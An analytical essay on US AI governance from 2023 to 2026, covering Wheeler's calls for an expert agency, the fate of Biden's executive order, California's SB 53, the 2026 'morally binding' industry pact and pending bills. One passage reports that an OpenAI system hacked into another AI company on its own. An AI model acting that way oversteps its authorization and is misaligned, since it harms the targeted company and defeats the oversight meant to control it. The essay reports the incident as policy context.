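The Supreme Court made vague laws even riskier on June 28, 2024, when it overruled its 1984 *Chevron* decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Under *Chevron*, judges had generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what the law means.

This changed the assumption behind statutes like the 1996 Act. Under *Chevron*, Congress could leave a difficult point vague and expect the agency to settle it, unless the point was important enough to count as a major question. Now an agency can lose on smaller points too if a judge reads the law differently. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, for example by letting it define a term or decide what is reasonable. But the sponsors have to write that into the bill, where opponents can see it and object.

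Wheeler responded that October in Brookings' *As technology races forward* (2024), arguing that the Court had weakened the country's first line of defense against AI and, by disabling expert agencies, had passed the decisions to the AI companies. He overstated the earlier ruling, *West Virginia*, when he wrote that agencies could now address only issues specifically identified in statute. It requires clear authorization only for major questions. His worry about expertise is harder to dismiss. He quoted Justice Elena Kagan, who said in a case about the internet that she and her colleagues were not "the nine greatest experts" on it.

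By then Wheeler was less hopeful about Congress. He wrote that it should "of course" act, but he doubted that a Congress unable to pass a federal budget could manage anything so complex. He was now defending the older agencies he had described a year before as too rigid for the digital age.

### Wheeler's lessons from the 1996 Act

Wheeler returned to the 1996 Act on its thirtieth anniversary. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition*, published in February 2026, counts more than 300 AI bills introduced in Congress and about 1,200 in state legislatures. Congress had many proposals, which fits Welch's complaint about one-off bills.

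Wheeler had used the Act in 2023 to show how laws pass, and this time he used it to show what a law should regulate. In 1996, telephone, cable and broadcasting were starting to merge as everything became digital. He argued that Congress concentrated on stopping established companies from using their control of essential facilities to shut out competitors, rather than trying to predict the technology. Congress left the details to the FCC, which carried out more than 100 rulemakings and other actions.

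He saw similar chokepoints in AI chips, cloud computing, models and applications. He proposed that an independent expert agency first require the companies controlling them to give others access on fair terms, subject to safety and national security. The agency could then address the effects of AI through safety audits, civil rights protections and antitrust enforcement.

The history is less encouraging than the proposal. Wheeler acknowledged that "scale won" after 1996. Broadcasting became more concentrated, local cable companies merged into a few national ones, and much of the old AT&T came back together. This happened despite a statute meant to promote competition and a standing agency to enforce it. He concluded that competition policy needs constant vigilance, but a law cannot guarantee that an agency's leaders will be vigilant.

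Others describe the Act differently. In *The Telecommunications Act of 1996 at 30*, Jamison, Fischer and colleagues (2026) stress that it contained detailed rules for opening markets, so it was not vague throughout. *Beyond Preemption*, an R Street Institute conversation with Thierer and the telecommunications analyst Blair Levin, draws the lesson that AI needs a comprehensive national framework that overrides state and local rules.

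Wheeler also insisted that the second step of his plan was impossible without the first, because nobody can audit a system they cannot see or test. But an auditor can inspect a model without its owner opening it to competitors. The 2023 order had already required developers to report their safety tests to the government, but not to share anything with their rivals. Congress could pass a law on safety testing without first settling who gets access to chips, cloud computing and models, and fewer companies would have a reason to oppose a narrower bill.

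## 2025 and 2026: the repeal of the order and Wheeler's case since

Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, directing officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his goal of American dominance in AI. Wheeler had been right that a new president could easily cancel the policy, but only partly right about how much would disappear with it.

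### What survived

Trump told the Office of Management and Budget to rewrite its guidance on how federal agencies use AI. OMB's new memorandum, M-25-21 of April 2025, kept the chief AI officers and a set of minimum practices for uses that OMB now called "high-impact". These practices included testing a system before use, human oversight and a way for people to appeal.

The guidance outlived the order partly because the AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI. Trump could change the contents, but OMB still had to publish something. The Act does not mention chief AI officers, though, so the administration must have kept them by choice. The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department announced in the week of the order, also outlived it. In June 2025 Commerce renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

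The reporting requirement for large models, which Wheeler had considered the order's most consequential provision, did much worse. In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had used the Defense Production Act to make developers hand over information, including safety test results. That September, Commerce proposed a rule to make this reporting regular. Each quarter, companies would have had to report any training run above 10^26 operations, or any computing cluster above the order's threshold, that they had under way or planned within six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer Commerce's questions about security, model weights and red-team tests.

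Commerce had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order, and the quarterly reports never began.

The Commerce Department's slowness mattered as well as the election. If Commerce had finished the rule early in 2024, Trump could not have removed it with a signature. Commerce would normally have had to propose a repeal, take public comments and defend its reasons in court. Wheeler's contrast between orders and statutes leaves out regulations like this, which are harder to remove than an order but easier than a law. A rule finished in the last months of Biden's term would have had less protection, because the Congressional Review Act lets a new Congress and president cancel recent rules quickly, by simple majorities.

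### California's law and the attempts to override it

California put similar duties into a statute in September 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. He had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold Biden used. Since January 2026, the largest of them have had to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days (Gadinis 2026, *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*). The law also protects whistleblowers, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

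Biden's order required companies to report confidentially to the federal government, in some cases before training began. California's SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish their plans and follow them. Neither gave officials the power to stop a release, and a company with billions in revenue could treat California's $1 million penalty as a minor expense. But SB 53, unlike the federal reporting requirement, is still in force. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on the law a year after it passed, Ziosi (2026) expects how California carries out the law to affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

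Republicans in Washington have tried several times to block state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of these laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the ban. In December Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws he considered burdensome, and asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state rules.

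Trump's December order had the same limits Wheeler had described in Biden's. A president can tell government lawyers to sue California but cannot repeal a California statute.

People who want a federal law disagree about what should happen to the state ones. Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that a federal AI law could help both consumers and industry, but only if it replaces the "regulatory patchwork" of state rules. Rubenstein (2026) takes nearly the opposite position in *The Myth of Inevitability*, published in the online law and policy journal *Just Security*. He thinks states have an opening, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect people unless Congress acts. Wheeler looked to Congress for lasting rules and said much less about the states, which have so far produced more of them.

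### Wheeler on Trump's national framework

The White House released its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence on March 20, 2026. Eleven days later, Wheeler and Bill Baer, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, responded in Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026). They said the framework listed AI's effects but ignored what they saw as the cause, the power of a few companies.

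They organized their alternative around four words. Accountability means the people who control AI's essential capabilities must answer for the consequences of their decisions. Access means other businesses can connect to models and computing power on fair and nondiscriminatory terms. Agency concerns whether decisions are made by a few chief executives or by competitive markets working within public rules. Action means enforceable obligations, with penalties for breaking them, and it "requires an expert federal agency" to set them.

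Most of this extends the argument about chokepoints that Wheeler had made a month earlier. The remedy is the same one he proposed in 2023, though he now put more emphasis on market power and less on the limits of executive orders. He had less to say about those limits because Trump's framework consisted largely of recommendations to Congress. Wheeler and Baer mocked these as "Congress should" bromides, a slightly odd complaint from Wheeler, who had spent three years saying that Congress should act. Their stronger objection was that the recommendations did not make anyone responsible for the harms.

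They also contrasted doomsday scenarios, in which machines escape human control, with what they called the more immediate and tangible risk of concentrated power. That contrast has held up poorly, because by September Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, was investigating OpenAI after one of its systems hacked into another AI company on its own, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Fair access to models would not have prevented that. Safety rules might have, and Wheeler's agency could write those too, but the March article barely covers them.

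### Standards with someone to enforce them

Wheeler was more willing to work with the companies' own ideas in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), published on July 1. Two weeks earlier, at a G7 summit in France, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a US-led body to set AI standards. Wheeler thought the proposal was self-serving but worth accepting if it were changed to include governments and civil society and to make the standards enforceable.

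Wheeler gave two precedents from finance. The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, and countries that ignore them risk being blacklisted. The Basel Committee sets capital requirements for banks, which national regulators enforce using legal powers they already have. No American regulator has comparable power over AI developers, so his plan for international standards would still depend on Congress.

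Hassabis published a fuller version on July 14. He modeled it on FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, which Wheeler had also cited in 2023. Three analysts examined the plan in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to release a model in the United States. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement.

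The analysts saw funding as the main threat to independence. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and the ratings proved unreliable. FINRA tries to avoid this problem by giving public members a majority on its board, although the analysts noted continuing concerns about those members' conflicts of interest. They wanted neutral funding for writing the safety standards, with industry money going only to shared testing tools. They also pointed out that a testing body sees only what companies choose to show it unless it has guaranteed access to their models. FINRA does not have this problem because federal securities law requires brokers to submit to a self-regulator.

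### The "morally binding" pact

On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI, signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump described it as "morally binding" (Singh, 2026, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*).

The companies agreed to four steps. They would monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and would prevent the models from hacking into systems. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that an internal team at each company would check that these controls worked. An independent auditor would also assess them, and a committee of the company's board would review the findings. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police'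 AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the signers as saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

The White House announced no means of enforcing the pact. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump continued to oppose. Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misused AI, but he did not mention the FTC.

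Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed to hire an auditor, form the internal team and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. They promised to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, and to "aim" for a first meeting of the board committee by then. They set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

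This is more specific than the voluntary commitments of July 2023, which had no deadlines and, like Biden's order, did not require an outside auditor. But Amazon and Microsoft, which signed in 2023, are not among the six.

Wheeler had already written about the companies' promises in September, before the pact, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*. It reviewed current efforts to regulate the most advanced models and argued that AI labs' decisions had to serve the public interest. After the signing, Wheeler (2026) objected in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the pact left the companies free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. The December terms support his objection, because each company hires its own auditor and writes the internal standards that its controls must meet. A company with low standards could therefore pass its audit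 easily.

Cato was friendlier to the pact. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) called it in many ways a positive step and a path toward a standard for self-regulation, but acknowledged that it left other questions about governing advanced AI unanswered. The argument for starting with self-regulation is stronger than Wheeler allows. Six companies agreed to outside audits within months, while Congress has failed for years to require any. If the audits work, legislators will have a tested procedure to copy, and the signers have said in writing that they might accept a law.

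### Would a standing agency last?

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, also thinks that company procedures should come first, but he does not trust companies to check themselves. In an article published twelve days before the pact, he argued that a written standard and independent auditors to test every lab against it were still missing. The pact provides auditors but not a common standard.

He bases his argument against a new federal agency on *Trump v. Slaughter*, the June 2026 ruling that let presidents fire FTC commissioners at will. He reads the ruling to mean that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House, as would a new AI regulator. Trump had just posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. Gadinis took this as a warning about who would control the regulator.

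The ruling weakens the design Wheeler and his co-authors proposed in 2020, because a president who can fire commissioners at will does not have to wait for their staggered terms to end.

Wheeler has complained that the FCC, his old agency, has been turned into a weapon under Trump. In September 2025 its chairman, Brendan Carr, publicly threatened action over remarks by the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel. ABC took Kimmel's program off the air within hours and kept it off for about a week. That December Carr told a Senate committee that the FCC was not an independent agency. The technology lobby had warned in 2023 that politicians could misuse a digital regulator in much this way.

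Even before *Slaughter*, a permanent agency did not guarantee lasting rules. The FCC has existed since 1934, but its most important internet policies have changed with the party in power, much as executive orders do. Wheeler's FCC adopted net neutrality in 2015, and his successor's FCC repealed it in 2017. The FCC restored it in 2024, and a federal appeals court struck it down in January 2025, citing *Loper Bright*. Congress and Trump cancelled Wheeler's privacy rules for internet providers in 2017, less than six months after the FCC adopted them.

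Still, Gadinis goes too far in concluding that a regulator under presidential control cannot work. Presidents have always been able to fire the head of the Food and Drug Administration, yet the agency has kept many unsafe drugs off the market. He wants to copy accounting, where private boards write the standards that companies follow, but that approach also needs government support. By his account, the international accounting board became independent only after the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to recognize its rules unless it changed. If *Slaughter* reaches as far as he says, the president can fire the SEC's commissioners too.

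Wheeler does not seem to have answered this objection. In his G7 article, published two days after the ruling, he called for enforceable standards without mentioning the ruling. He could reply that a statute can protect its own rules even when it cannot protect the regulator. Congress could write the duty of care directly into law and let state attorneys general or injured people, as well as the agency, sue to enforce it. A president could then stop the agency from suing, but not the others. The duty of care would then be considerably more durable than the agency, although Wheeler usually presents the two as parts of one plan.

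### Congress after the elections

Congress has passed at least one narrow law on AI since the repeal. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a request. The FTC enforces this rule, in line with MacCarthy's earlier recommendation to use existing agencies for AI in general.

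Congress passed no broader rules for AI developers before the elections. In September 2026, Republican Senator Rick Scott reminded the Associated Press that Congress had not even passed a budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" House Speaker Mike Johnson said technology had made the House AI task force's proposals obsolete. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate than before but did not expect them to move quickly.

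Several proposals would create a new federal body, though none would create the kind of commission Wheeler had in mind:

| Proposal | Who would oversee AI |
|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | A new cabinet department, with a pause on advanced AI development |
| Senate Republican leader John Thune's plan | An office able to block a model's release |
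| The Treasury's plan | A body like FINRA, reporting to a Treasury official |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal | A testing program inside the Department of Energy |

Gadinis objects that the president could fire the officials running the bodies that Sanders, Thune and the Treasury want. The president can also fire the officials who run the Department of Energy. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, has offered another framework for advanced AI. Cato would support it only if it overrode state laws.

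Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. It will also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto, which Democrats cannot reach without Republican votes.

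Trump is more likely to sign a law that overrides state rules, since he has asked his advisers to draft one. Democrats could support such a law in exchange for federal safety requirements. The danger for them is a bill that replaces SB 53 with something weaker, because that law would be as hard for a later Congress to repeal as the strong one Wheeler wanted.
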